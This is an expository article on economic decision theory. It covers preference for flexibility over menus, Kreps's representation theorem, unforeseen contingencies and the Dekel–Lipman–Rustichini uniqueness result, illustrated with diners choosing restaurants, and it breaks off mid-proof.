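# Preference for Flexibility as Evidence of Unforeseen Contingencies

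## Choosing a menu now and an item from it later

In decision theory, an agent has a preference for flexibility if it ranks a larger set of future options at least as high as any smaller set drawn from it. Some agents will even give something up to keep open an option that they may never use. Economists have studied this pattern since the 1960s, in part because it might be evidence that an agent knows there are relevant possibilities it has not thought of, which is harder to observe. They call these possibilities unforeseen contingencies.

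The standard example, which goes back to the economist David Kreps, is a restaurant. A woman reserves a table today for a dinner some weeks away and will order her meal that night. One restaurant in town serves only steak, another only chicken, and a third both. If she reserves at the steak house, she can't order chicken, even if she turns out to want it that night.

A *menu* is any nonempty set of options from which the agent will later pick one. Economists write it in braces, so the three restaurants are {steak}, {chicken} and {steak, chicken}. A contract that gives a manager the right to make certain decisions next year is also a menu, because it fixes which actions she can choose from. The diner's *ex ante preference* is her ranking of menus today. An *ex post preference* is a ranking of single dishes that may determine what she orders on the night.

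Economists mostly infer rankings from choices instead of asking for them, an approach called revealed preference. If all three restaurants charge the same and the diner reserves at the one that serves both dishes, an observer concludes that she ranks {steak, chicken} at least as high as the other two menus. With enough such choices, the observer has her whole ranking and can look for a *representation* of it, a formula V that assigns a number to every menu such that V(x) is at least V(y) exactly when she ranks menu x at least as high as menu y. The diner only has to choose as if she computed V, and she need not know that it exists.

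### The standard rule

Suppose the diner knows exactly what she will want on the night. Then a menu is worth to her what its best dish is worth, because she will order that dish and ignore the rest. If u(b) is the utility of dish b, the rule is

V(x) = the largest u(b) among the dishes b in x.

Let steak have utility 3 and chicken 2. Then V({steak}) = 3, V({chicken}) = 2, and V({steak, chicken}) = max(3, 2) = 3, so the menu with both dishes is exactly as good as the steak house. If she liked chicken more, it would be as good as the chicken restaurant. Whatever the utilities, a combined menu can never be better than both of the separate menus, because its best dish is always the best dish on one of them.

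*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) makes the same point about a dinner menu chosen months ahead. If someone strictly prefers {steak, chicken} to both {steak} and {chicken}, no single known future preference can generate that ranking. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) uses "revealed preference" more narrowly, for a condition that agents satisfy if they follow the standard rule and violate if they strictly value the combined menu.

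An agent has a *preference for flexibility* if, whenever menu x contains everything in menu y, she ranks x at least as high as y. This condition is weak, though people can fail it (a dieter may prefer a restaurant without desserts). The standard rule satisfies it because adding a dish cannot lower the best utility on the menu, so observing it gives no reason to think that the agent is unsure of anything. An agent has a *strict preference for flexibility* if there are two menus whose combination she ranks strictly above either one alone, which the standard rule does not allow. Barberà and Grodal (2026), in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, instead reserve the unqualified term for an agent who always prefers a set to its subsets, even when both contain the same best element.

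A little doubt is enough to produce the strict form. Suppose the diner is waiting for a medical test result that she thinks is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad result would put her off red meat. Steak will be worth 3 to her after a good result and 0 after a bad one, while chicken will be worth 2 either way. The steak house is then worth 1.5 on average and the chicken restaurant 2. At the restaurant that serves both, she will order steak after a good result and chicken after a bad one, for an average of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Although she still eats only one dish, she gains 0.5 by ordering after she has the result, and she would give up any amount less than that to keep both dishes available.

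The economist Tjalling Koopmans wrote about this before Kreps, in the 1962 discussion paper *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, which he published as a book chapter in 1964. In the conference volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he describes that work as an attempt to express formally a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. He had in mind later choices between different goods at one time, and also between the same goods spread differently over time. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in their survey *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, add that unforeseen contingencies were part of his motivation, so the idea of connecting them to a preference for flexibility is older than Kreps's theorem.

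### Four ways of not knowing

The diner with the medical test faces nothing unforeseen, because she can say what might happen and what she will order in each case. Other people who are uncertain about the future cannot say as much, and the differences affect what their choices could show. The economist Evan Piermont (2017) illustrates most of these differences with an example in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*. Hal will buy a smartphone in six months, when the shop will offer phones x, y and z.

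In the case of *foreseen uncertainty*, Hal knows about all three phones but does not know what they will cost or how well they will perform. His best choice depends on those facts, so he would like to wait until he has the prices.

An event with *probability zero* is different from an unforeseen one. Suppose Hal has considered whether the maker of phone y might go out of business before he buys, and is sure that it will not. He gives the possibility no weight, and he may be wrong, but he has not overlooked it.

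Under *naive unawareness*, Hal has never heard of phone z and does not suspect that there are phones he has not heard of. If he already knows whether he prefers x or y, he sees no reason to delay his choice. The gap in his knowledge does not affect how much he values keeping his options open, because he is unaware of it.

Under *introspective unawareness*, Hal has never heard of phone z either, but he is aware that his list may be incomplete. He can imagine preferring something to x and y, but he cannot know that it is z. Piermont thinks this is ordinary, since most people would admit that they cannot conceive of all future technologies. Hal now has a reason to wait even if the prices of x and y are settled, because he may come across something better than what he would choose today.

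In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues reject the view, common among economists outside this literature, that an unforeseen contingency is just an event with probability zero. They point out that if an event x is unforeseen, an uninformative remark of the form "x might or might not happen" can change the agent's decision. If someone tells Hal that the maker of phone y might or might not go out of business, he has no reason to reconsider, because he has already thought about both outcomes. But if someone tells him that there might or might not be a phone called z, he may hold off and look into it. That remark is true whatever the facts are, so it only brings a possibility to his attention.

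The survey also argues from contracts. One advantage of a short contract over a long one is that the parties can better anticipate what will matter next year than what will matter in twenty years. If "unforeseen" meant "given probability zero", the parties would see no disadvantage in leaving distant possibilities out of a long contract, so they would not see this advantage in a short one. People who choose short contracts for this reason must have some sense that they are missing something.

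On this account, an unforeseen contingency is typically one the agent could have thought of with more time but did not. Not every oversight matters. Someone choosing a route to work overlooks building sites, ambulances and much else, but if he has a good estimate of how long each route takes, he will choose the same route anyway.

Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, argues that choices alone can distinguish unawareness from probability zero. In his example, someone is buying a firm that may face a lawsuit. Under contract 1 the lawsuit is the buyer's responsibility, and under contract 2 it is the seller's. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit happens. A buyer who is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 may be giving the lawsuit probability zero, and one who is indifferent between 2 and 3 may be giving probability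 zero to there being no lawsuit. Probability zero cannot explain indifference among all three, because an event and its negation cannot both have probability zero. A buyer with those preferences is probably unaware of the lawsuit, having missed the clauses about it in a long document.

This works only as long as she keeps missing them. Schipper grants that if describing a contract can itself alert the buyer, her choices will reveal very little about unawareness. She would also be indifferent whether or not she suspected that the document contained something important, so her indifference does not distinguish a naive buyer from an introspective one.

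### Savage's complete list

The standard economic theory of choice under uncertainty starts from a complete list of what might happen, which makes unforeseen contingencies hard to fit into it. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage defines a state of the world as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns one consequence to every state. In his example, five good eggs are already in the bowl for an omelet, and a sixth may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is the act that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg or a five-egg omelet, with a saucer to wash in both cases. The person ranks such acts. If the ranking satisfies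 Savage's axioms, an observer can work out from it how much she values each consequence and how probable she thinks each state is. The theory takes the states, and what each act leads to in each of them, as given, so her personal beliefs enter only as the probabilities she assigns to states already on her list.

Savage considered the objection that people may not know what their acts lead to, and he replied that they can add states. A cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet faces four states instead of two. This works for any doubt the cook can put into words, but not for introspective unawareness, because she would have to name the missing possibility in order to add it. Assigning it zero probability does not help, since she can do that only for an event already on her list. Waiting has no special role either, because the person chooses a complete plan once and, in Savage's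 words, "there is nothing for him to wait for". He knew that nobody can plan a whole life this way and called the idea "utterly ridiculous". He advised applying the theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions of a problem, though he could give no general criteria for choosing them. Dekel and colleagues show in the 1998 survey what can go wrong in a small world. An agent distinguishes only rain from no rain and has not thought about a revolution in Haiti. Buying an umbrella has a definite payoff in each of his two states. Investing in Haiti pays 10 without a revolution and loses 100 with one, whether or not it rains, so the investment has no single consequence in his "rain" state and is not an act in Savage's sense. Ghirardato's *Coping With Ignorance* starts from the fact that this is the normal situation, since real decision makers have to devise the states, outcomes and actions themselves.

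### What an observer can see

Asking people whether they think they have overlooked something raises two difficulties. Savage objected to settling questions of preference by introspection and wanted decisions to settle them, at least in principle. Piermont points out that asking a person about things she has not thought of may also prompt her to think of them, which changes what the observer set out to measure. Evidence from choices would avoid asking, and in 1992 Kreps proposed looking for a wish to keep options open. But Hal would want to put off his choice whether he was waiting for prices or suspected that there were phones he had never heard of, and an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. This raises the question of whether an observer who sees only choices can tell that an agent knows its foresight is incomplete.

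## Kreps's theorem: valuing open options as uncertainty about future tastes

In 1979, Kreps started from an agent's ranking of menus, without assuming any list of what might happen. He looked for the conditions under which she chooses as if she were unsure of her later tastes and expected to pick the item she then liked best from whatever menu she had. Two conditions are enough, and when a ranking satisfies them, an observer can construct a set of possible later tastes from the ranking itself.

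### The theorem

Let B be a finite set of items, such as all the dishes that restaurants in town might serve. The agent ranks the menus that someone could make up from B. Her ranking is complete, so she can compare any two menus, and it is transitive, so if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Write x ∪ y for the menu that combines x and y. Kreps's two conditions, with his numbering, are:

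- (1.3) If x contains everything in y, then x is at least as good as y.
- (1.5) If x ∪ y is exactly as good as x, then x ∪ y ∪ z is exactly as good as x ∪ z, for every menu z.

Condition (1.3) is the preference for flexibility. Condition (1.5) means that if adding options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them after the menu has grown doesn't improve it either.

Kreps proved that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies (1.3) and (1.5) if and only if there are a finite set S, and a number U(b, s) for every item b and every s in S, such that this formula represents the ranking:

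V(x) = the sum, over all s in S, of the largest U(b, s) among the items b in x.

The agent chooses menu x today and learns which s holds before she picks an item. She then picks the item on x with the highest utility under that s. Because she does not yet know s, she values the menu today by adding up these highest utilities over all s, which amounts to averaging them with equal probabilities. Each s is only a label for a ranking of the items, which is a possible ex post preference. Economists call this ranking a *subjective state* because the observer infers it from the agent's choices rather than supplying it. The *subjective state space* is the set of all these rankings. If S has one member, the formula is the standard rule. The diner waiting for a medical test result needs two members, one for each result, with utilities half the earlier figures because each result has probability one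 half.

### What the two conditions rule out

The dieter who prefers a restaurant without desserts violates (1.3). Condition (1.5) must hold whenever Kreps's formula represents a ranking. If adding chicken to {steak} leaves V unchanged, then every term in the sum is unchanged, because a larger menu cannot lower the best utility in any state. Steak is therefore at least as good as chicken in every state, so adding chicken to {steak, fish} cannot raise V either.

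An agent who judges each menu by its worst case can violate (1.5). Suppose a diner will soon learn whether she is allergic to fish or to poultry. Whichever of fish and chicken she can eat will be worth 1 to her, and the other will be worth 0. She can eat steak in both cases but dislikes it, so it is worth 0. The menu {steak} therefore has a worst case of 0. The worst case is also 0 for {steak, chicken}, because she may be allergic to poultry, and for {steak, fish}, because she may be allergic to fish. With all three dishes she is sure of getting 1. Adding chicken doesn't change the value of {steak}, but it raises the value of {steak, fish} from 0 to 1. Her ranking satisfies (1.3) but violates (1.5), so no formula of Kreps's type can represent it. Dekel and colleagues make this point about worst-case evaluation in their 2001 paper.

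Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that any ranking that satisfies (1.3), including those that also satisfy (1.5), has a worst-case representation, in which a menu's value is the lowest, over a set of subjective states, of the best utility it offers in each state. So finding a formula of Kreps's type does not establish that the agent weighs her possible tastes against one another, because the same choices fit an extreme pessimist with different utilities in the states.

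Condition (1.5) is related to diminishing returns. A value function is submodular if the gain from adding an item never increases as the menu grows. A ranking shows whether there is a gain but not how large it is, so (1.5) requires only that a gain of zero stay zero as the menu grows. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, call it ordinal submodularity for this reason. Kreps wrote the condition in two ways, and *Ordinal notions of submodularity* (2008) shows that they are equivalent for transitive rankings that satisfy (1.3).

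Without some restriction of this kind, the theorem would have no content. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique also show that *every* complete and transitive ranking of menus from a finite set has a similar formula if the modeller may subtract the best utility in some states as well as add it in others. With three items, 14 states are always enough. Under Kreps's conditions the modeller never has to subtract, so each state counts in favour of the menu that does better in it.

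### Building the states out of the ranking

To complete the proof, Kreps had to show that every ranking with both properties has such a formula, which meant constructing the states using only comparisons of menus.

He began with a relation between menus. Menu x *dominates* menu y if x ∪ y is exactly as good as x, so that adding y to x gains nothing. Domination has two properties that the proof needs:

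- If x dominates both y and z, it dominates y ∪ z. Since y adds nothing to x, condition (1.5) implies that it adds nothing to x ∪ z, which is itself as good as x.
- If x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. Since z adds nothing to y, it adds nothing to x ∪ y, which is as good as x. So x ∪ y ∪ z is as good as x, and by (1.3) the smaller menu x ∪ z can't be better than that.

Let f(x) be the union of all the menus that x dominates. By the first property, x also dominates f(x), so f(x) is the largest set that x dominates, and it is exactly as good as x.

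An example from Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, restated here in terms of food, shows how f works. Their agent Bob will rank either steak first, chicken second and soup last, or chicken first, steak second and soup last. He may prefer chicken to steak but will never prefer soup, so f({steak}) = {steak, soup}. Similarly, f({chicken}) = {chicken, soup}. A menu with both steak and chicken dominates everything, and {soup} dominates only itself. Another agent, Alice, is certain that she will rank steak first, so for her f({steak}) contains all three dishes.

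The function f is a closure operator, meaning that f(x) always contains x, applying f a second time changes nothing, and if one menu contains another, its f contains the other's f. Chambers, Miller and Yenmez (2020), in *Closure and preferences*, show that this part of Kreps's argument holds even if the agent cannot compare every pair of menus. Under a few mild conditions, a ranking, complete or not, satisfies Kreps's axiom exactly when it coincides with a comparison of closures.

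Kreps used the closed sets as his states, meaning the sets s with f(s) = s. Bob has four: {soup}, {steak, soup}, {chicken, soup} and the set of all three dishes. In state s, an item has utility 0 if it belongs to s and 1 if it does not, so the state {steak, soup} is a later taste in which Bob values only chicken. A menu scores 0 in state s if all its items belong to s, and 1 otherwise. Each menu therefore has a row of zeros and ones, one for each state.

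These rows agree with the agent's ranking. Suppose menu x scores at least as high as menu y in every state. One of the states is f(x), where x scores 0, so y also scores 0 there. This means that y lies inside f(x), so x dominates y. Therefore x is as good as x ∪ y, which by (1.3) is at least as good as y.

Suppose also that x scores 1 and y scores 0 in some state s, so that y lies inside s but x does not. Since y lies inside s, f(y) lies inside f(s), which is s. So x does not lie inside f(y), which means y does not dominate x. The combined menu x ∪ y is then strictly better than y, and since x is as good as x ∪ y, x is strictly better than y.

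The last step is to number the menus from worst to best, giving equally good menus the same number. The *aggregator* u maps each row of scores to the number of any menu with that row. By the argument above, menus with the same row are equally good, so each row gets only one number. The aggregator is strictly increasing because a menu that does better in some state and no worse in any other has a higher number. This is the *ordinal* form of the theorem, in which V(x) = u(best utility in each state) for some strictly increasing u.

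### Steak and chicken

In Kreps's steak-and-chicken case, the diner expects to want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1. If the dish she wants is worth 1 to her and the other 0, then {steak} is worth 0.9, {chicken} 0.1 and {steak, chicken} 1. The observer sees only that she ranks the restaurant with both dishes first, the steak house second and the chicken restaurant third, not the probabilities or values behind that ranking.

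From that ranking he can carry out the construction. Neither dish dominates the other, because the combined menu is strictly better than either alone, so f({steak}) = {steak} and f({chicken}) = {chicken}. The closed sets are {steak}, {chicken} and the set of both. In the state that corresponds to both dishes, everything has utility 0 and no menu ever scores, so he can leave it out. The other two give:

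| | State {steak} | State {chicken} |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of steak | 0 | 1 |
| Utility of chicken | 1 | 0 |

The labels are awkward, because the state {steak} is the one in which she wants chicken. The menu {steak} has the row (0, 1), {chicken} has (1, 0), and {steak, chicken} has (1, 1). Any strictly increasing aggregator ranks (1, 1) highest. To match the diner's ranking, it must also rank (0, 1) above (1, 0).

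An unweighted sum of these scores fails because it gives the steak house and the chicken restaurant 1 each, so the observer has to weight the states before adding. A weight of 0.1 on the state {steak} and 0.9 on the state {chicken} gives 0.9, 0.1 and 1, the values that Kreps's probabilities produce.

The ordinal form can be made additive because suitable weights always exist. The *loss* of a menu x is the total weight of the states in which it scores 0, which are the closed sets that contain f(x). The weighted sum of scores is the total weight minus the loss, so it represents the ranking if equally good menus have equal losses and worse menus have larger ones. The observer can arrange this by starting with the best menus and working down. When he reaches a group of equally good menus, he has already chosen the weight of every closed set strictly larger than one in the group, because those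 larger sets are strictly better. For each closed set in the group, he adds up the weights of the closed sets strictly larger than it. He then picks a target loss above all these sums and above the previous target, and gives each closed set in the group the positive weight that brings its loss up to the target. Multiplying the zeros and ones by the weights gives the utilities U(b, s) in Kreps's formula.

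For steak and chicken, he gives the set of both dishes a weight of 0, then picks a target of 0.1 for {steak} and 0.9 for {chicken}. Recovering the weight of each set from sums over the sets that contain it is an instance of Möbius inversion, a technique from combinatorics. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, uses a version of it in a simple proof of Kreps's theorem.

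### Why the probabilities mean nothing

The observer could have picked targets of 0.4 and 0.6 instead, making the three menus worth 0.6, 0.4 and 1, and the ranking would be the same. The 0.9 and 0.1 come from the story about the diner, and nobody could recover them from her choices.

Even if he knew that the values were 0.9, 0.1 and 1, he would not know the probabilities, because V depends only on the product of each state's probability and utility. Another diner might expect to want steak with probability 0.1 and chicken with probability 0.9, but get a utility of 9 from steak and only 1/9 from chicken when she wants them. She would also value the steak house at 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the chicken restaurant at 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. Although she is nearly certain that she will want chicken, she would make all the same bookings as the diner who is nearly certain that she will want steak.

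In Savage's theory a consequence has the same utility in every state, so a person who would rather have a prize if it rains than if it does not reveals that she thinks rain is more likely. Kreps's agent is uncertain about her future utilities, so no prize is sure to have the same utility in every state. In their 1998 survey, Dekel and colleagues conclude that the model contains no meaningful subjective probabilities. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, likewise concludes that standard representations of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs. In his model the ranking of menus may also depend on objective states, such as facts that an outsider could check, and he uses that dependence to elicit beliefs.

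Kreps wrote that the agent need not accept the representation as true. This caveat matters more than the usual disclaimer in decision theory, because some agents who satisfy both conditions, such as a diner who just likes long menus, have no view about their future tastes.

### One ranking, many sets of states

Suppose this diner chooses among menus drawn from steak, chicken and fish. She always prefers a longer menu and is indifferent between menus of the same length. Her ranking satisfies (1.3), and it satisfies (1.5) because adding dishes is worthless to her only if they are all already on the menu. By Kreps's theorem, she chooses as if she were uncertain about her tastes. Dekel and colleagues (2001) use this ranking to show that her choices do not determine what those tastes are.

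One set of states that works has ties in it:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In s₁ she wants steak, and if she can't have it she does not care which of the others she gets. The other two states are the same with chicken and fish as the favourite. But the following states, which have no ties, also work:

| | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
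| Steak | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Here she always has a second choice. In t₁ she ranks steak first, then fish, then chicken. In t₂ the order is chicken, steak, fish, and in t₃ it is fish, chicken, steak.

To value the menu {steak, chicken} with the tied states, take the larger of the steak and chicken entries in each column, which gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The untied states also give 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. By symmetry every menu of two dishes has the same value, and the full set of values is:

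| Menu | Tied states | Untied states | All six states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one dish | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Any two dishes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All three dishes | 6 | 6 | 12 |

All three columns rank menus by length, so all three represent her preference. An observer can use the tied set, the untied set, or both together, even though the two sets have no ex post preference in common. Kreps's own construction produces yet another set. Every set of dishes is closed for this diner, so his construction gives six states with utilities of 0 and 1, leaving out the set of all three dishes, where every dish has utility 0. With equal weights, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 3, 5 and 6.

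The looseness extends to the aggregator. Dekel and colleagues take the tied states and combine the best utilities a₁, a₂ and a₃ by the rule a₁ × a₂ + a₃. A single dish is then worth 3, {steak, chicken} is worth 5, the other two pairs are worth 4, and the full menu is worth 6. No sum over these same three tastes can reproduce that ranking. In the tied states each dish adds a fixed amount to any menu that lacks it, so if the single dishes are equally good, all the pairs must be equally good as well. Yet by Kreps's theorem some sum must work, and one does once the tastes change:

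| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Each single dish is now worth 7, {steak, chicken} 10, the other pairs 9 and the full menu 11, so the menus rank in the same order as before. Since an observer can always switch to a sum by changing the states, he can't tell from the ranking whether the agent combines the states' values by adding them.

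### What Theorem 2 leaves open

Kreps dealt with this looseness in his Theorem 2, which characterizes the changes to the states that preserve the ranking of menus. Dekel and colleagues remark that the set of permitted changes does not seem to have any simple or useful description. For the ordinal form, though, a result about closure operators in Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique leads to a test. A collection of possible tastes can serve as the states, with some strictly increasing aggregator, if it meets two requirements:

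- In each state, if the agent draws a line anywhere in her ranking of items, the items below the line form a closed set.
- For every closed set and every item outside it, there is a state in which she likes that item strictly better than everything in the set.

For the diner who likes long menus, every set is closed, so the requirement about lines excludes nothing. The other requirement is that each dish be her sole favourite in at least one state. Any collection of tastes that meets this requirement will do, regardless of how those tastes rank the dishes below first place or how many other tastes it includes. Her ranking of menus reveals nothing more about her supposed future preferences.

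Some facts hold in every representation. The diner who likes long menus needs at least three states, one for each favourite. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show how to compute this minimum for any ranking. It equals the size of the largest group of closed sets in which no set contains another and no set is an intersection of other closed sets. The minimum is one for Alice, two for Bob, and three for the diner, whose group consists of the three pairs of dishes. The tastes themselves are almost determined when there are only two dishes, but may not be when there are three or more. With two, a diner who strictly prefers {steak, chicken} to either dish alone must have a state in which she prefers steak and one in which she prefers chicken, and the only other possible kind of state is indifference.

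The states' lack of uniqueness limits what economists can do with them. Part of the appeal of Savage's theorem is that the probabilities it attributes to a person are unique, so it makes sense to call them hers. Dekel and colleagues argue that without similar uniqueness, the conclusion that the agent acts as if she had a coherent set of future possibilities in mind is much weaker. For example, whether the diner would care which dish she got if the steak ran out depends on whether the analyst uses the tied states or the untied ones. The analyst also has to know what the states are before assigning probabilities to them. Models with several agents, such as the two parties to a contract, need a set of states that the agents can share in order to express what is common knowledge between them.

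The size of the state space is also an unreliable measure of how much an agent worries about unforeseen contingencies, though it seems natural that a more worried agent would have more subjective states. The tied states are a strict subset of the six, and both sets represent the same diner, so two people with identical preferences could appear to differ in how worried they are. The problem is worse if the agent may sometimes prefer a smaller menu. For one such ranking, Dekel and colleagues construct two additive representations that share a state, which counts in favour of a menu in one representation and against it in the other. An observer could not tell whether the agent wanted to keep her options open for that contingency or close them off. Dekel and colleagues obtain a unique set of states by letting menus contain lotteries over the items and requiring each ex post preference to follow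 expected utility.

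## The Dekel–Lipman–Rustichini theorem: a unique set of possible future preferences

In Kreps's model, an observer cannot tell which future tastes to attribute to the diner who likes long menus, because the tied and the untied tastes both reproduce her ranking. In 2001, Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by having the agent also rank menus of lotteries over the items. If the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility under every possible future taste, her ranking of menus determines the set of tastes.

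### Menus of lotteries

Let B again be a finite set of items. A lottery β assigns a probability to each item, and Δ(B) is the set of all lotteries over B. For example, ½ chicken + ½ fish gives the diner each dish with probability ½. A menu is now any nonempty set of lotteries. A plain dish is a lottery that gives that dish for certain, so all of Kreps's menus are still available. On the night, the diner learns her taste, picks a lottery from the menu and eats the dish it produces.

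Dekel and colleagues concede that lotteries over main courses are artificial, but they argue that a diner presumably cares about spices, texture and temperature, so any dish she orders is already a gamble over those. Lotteries are also easy to describe and to create.

Under expected utility, a lottery is worth the average of its items' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Consider two menus that differ by one lottery:

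x₁ = {steak, ½ chicken + ½ fish}

x₂ = {steak, ½ chicken + ½ fish, ½ steak + ½ chicken}

The tied tastes s₁, s₂, s₃ and the untied tastes t₁, t₂, t₃ value them as follows.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ chicken + ½ fish | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| ½ steak + ½ chicken | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Best on x₁ | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
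| Best on x₂ | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the tied tastes, both menus are worth 5, so the diner is indifferent between them. The extra lottery adds nothing because in each state something on x₁ is at least as good. With the untied tastes, x₁ is worth 4.5 and x₂ is worth 5, so the diner strictly prefers x₂. In t₂ this diner likes chicken best and steak second, and a coin toss between those two is better than anything on x₁. In Kreps's model, the two diners would make all the same choices.

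### The axioms

Write x ≻ y if the agent strictly prefers menu x, x ∼ y if she is indifferent, and x ⪰ y if x is at least as good. To mix two menus, take every lottery on one and every lottery on the other and average them with fixed weights:

λx + (1−λ)y = the set of all λβ + (1−λ)γ, with β in x and γ in y.

For example, ½{steak, chicken} + ½{fish} is the menu {½ steak + ½ fish, ½ chicken + ½ fish}. The *convex hull* conv(x) contains every lottery the agent could produce by randomizing over the lotteries in the menu x. Dekel and colleagues use seven axioms.

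- *Weak order.* If x ≻ y, then y ≻ x is false. If neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ z holds, then x ≻ z does not hold either. This is the same as requiring ⪰ to be complete and transitive.
- *Continuity.* For every x, the menus better than x form an open set, and so do the menus worse than x. Small enough changes to two menus therefore never reverse a strict preference. The distance between two menus is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any lottery on either menu lies from the nearest lottery on the other.
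- *Nontriviality.* There are menus x and x′ with x ≻ x′.
- *Indifference to randomization.* For every x, x ∼ conv(x).
- *Independence.* If x ≻ x′, then λx + (1−λ)x̄ ≻ λx′ + (1−λ)x̄, for every menu x̄ and every λ above 0 and up to 1.
- *Weak independence.* The same implication holds whenever x contains x′.
- *Monotonicity.* If x contains x′, then x ⪰ x′. This is the preference for flexibility.

Indifference to randomization is a mild requirement. An agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility never gains by tossing a coin between two of them, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of their utilities and can't exceed the higher one. Someone who prefers to leave hard decisions to a coin would violate the requirement.

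Independence implies indifference to randomization, meaning that the agent is indifferent between a menu x and its convex hull conv(x). If x has k lotteries and 0 < λ < 1/k, every lottery in conv(x) is an average that puts a weight of at least 1/k on some lottery in x, so it equals λ times that lottery plus 1−λ times a lottery in conv(x). Hence λx + (1−λ)conv(x) = conv(x). Mixing conv(x) with itself also gives conv(x). If the agent strictly preferred x or conv(x) to the other, independence would make her strictly prefer one of these two mixtures to the other, but they are the same menu. Continuity extends the result to infinite menus.

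### The argument for independence

In ordinary choice under risk, the independence axiom concerns lotteries over prizes, but its usual defence can be illustrated with menus. Suppose one arrangement gives the diner menu x if a coin lands heads and x̄ if it lands tails, and another uses the same coin but gives her x′ instead of x on heads. The two arrangements differ only on heads, so she should prefer the one with the better menu in that case.

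For this argument to support independence as Dekel and colleagues state it, a coin toss between two menus must be as good as the mixed menu. They argue that a rational agent would be indifferent between the two. Suppose heads sends the diner to a restaurant with {steak, chicken} and tails sends her to one with {fish}. In circumstances where she prefers steak to chicken, the coin toss gives her ½ steak + ½ fish, and in those where she prefers chicken, it gives her ½ chicken + ½ fish.

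The mixed menu offers her those two lotteries, and she must choose between them before the toss. If her taste on the night satisfies the ordinary independence axiom, she prefers ½ steak + ½ fish to the other lottery exactly when she prefers steak to chicken. So she gets the same thing as before in every circumstance, and she should be indifferent between the two arrangements.

The diner only has to accept that some circumstances could make her prefer steak and that her taste would then satisfy independence. She doesn't need to know what those circumstances are. Dekel and colleagues designed the argument for an agent who is fully rational except that she may not know all the states of the world.

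Independence assumes that the diner doesn't care whether the coin is tossed before or after she chooses. With the mixed menu, she has to decide between steak and chicken even though the coin may give her fish anyway. A diner who finds such decisions tiring would rather toss first and choose only if she has to. She would violate independence for a reason unrelated to her expectations about the future.

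### Three kinds of representation

All three of their representations have the form

V(x) = u(the best utility U(β, s) that x offers in each state s),

where u is the aggregator and each U(·, s) is an expected-utility function. If a menu has no best lottery, the supremum replaces the maximum.

In a *weak expected-utility representation*, V is continuous, no two states have the same ranking of lotteries, and every state is relevant. With finitely many states, a state is relevant if the agent is not indifferent between some two menus that offer the same best utility in every other state. Without this requirement, an observer could add states that have no effect on the agent's preferences. The aggregator need not be increasing. It may even take the worst case over the states, as it does for the diner with the unknown allergy, whose preferences violate Kreps's conditions.

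In an *ordinal expected-utility representation*, u is also strictly increasing. More utility in any state always makes the menu better.

An *additive expected-utility representation* is a weak one in which u is a weighted sum over the states, or an integral if there are infinitely many:

V(x) = ∫ sup U(β, s) μ(ds), with the supremum over β in x.

The measure μ gives the weight of each state. Weights may be negative, which allows for agents who sometimes want to restrict their later choices, for instance to avoid temptation.

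### Theorem 1: existence and uniqueness

A ranking has a weak expected-utility representation if and only if it satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality and indifference to randomization. If it has one with finitely many states, every such representation has the same subjective state space. If there are infinitely many states, the state spaces of any two representations have the same closure, meaning that they coincide once each includes the rankings it comes arbitrarily close to.

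To see why the states are unique, suppose that two representations describe the same agent and that a ranking s₀ belongs to only one of them. The lotteries over three items form a triangle, and expected utility makes each ranking's indifference curves straight lines. For every ranking in either representation, we can choose one of these lines and keep only the lotteries on it or on its worse side, which form a *lower contour set*. Let x be the menu of lotteries that lie in all these sets. Because the lines are straight, we can place them so that each forms one side of x.

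Now he removes the line for s₀, which enlarges the menu to x′. In every other ranking the best utility stays where it was, because that ranking's own line still limits it. In s₀ the best utility rises. The tied and untied tastes give a concrete case. In s₁ a lottery is worth 1 plus the probability of steak, and in t₁ it is worth 1 plus the probability of steak minus that of chicken. The other tastes follow the same patterns. Let x contain the lotteries that meet these limits:

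- No dish has a probability above ½.
- Steak's probability exceeds chicken's by at most ⅓, chicken's exceeds fish's by at most ⅓, and fish's exceeds steak's by at most ⅓.

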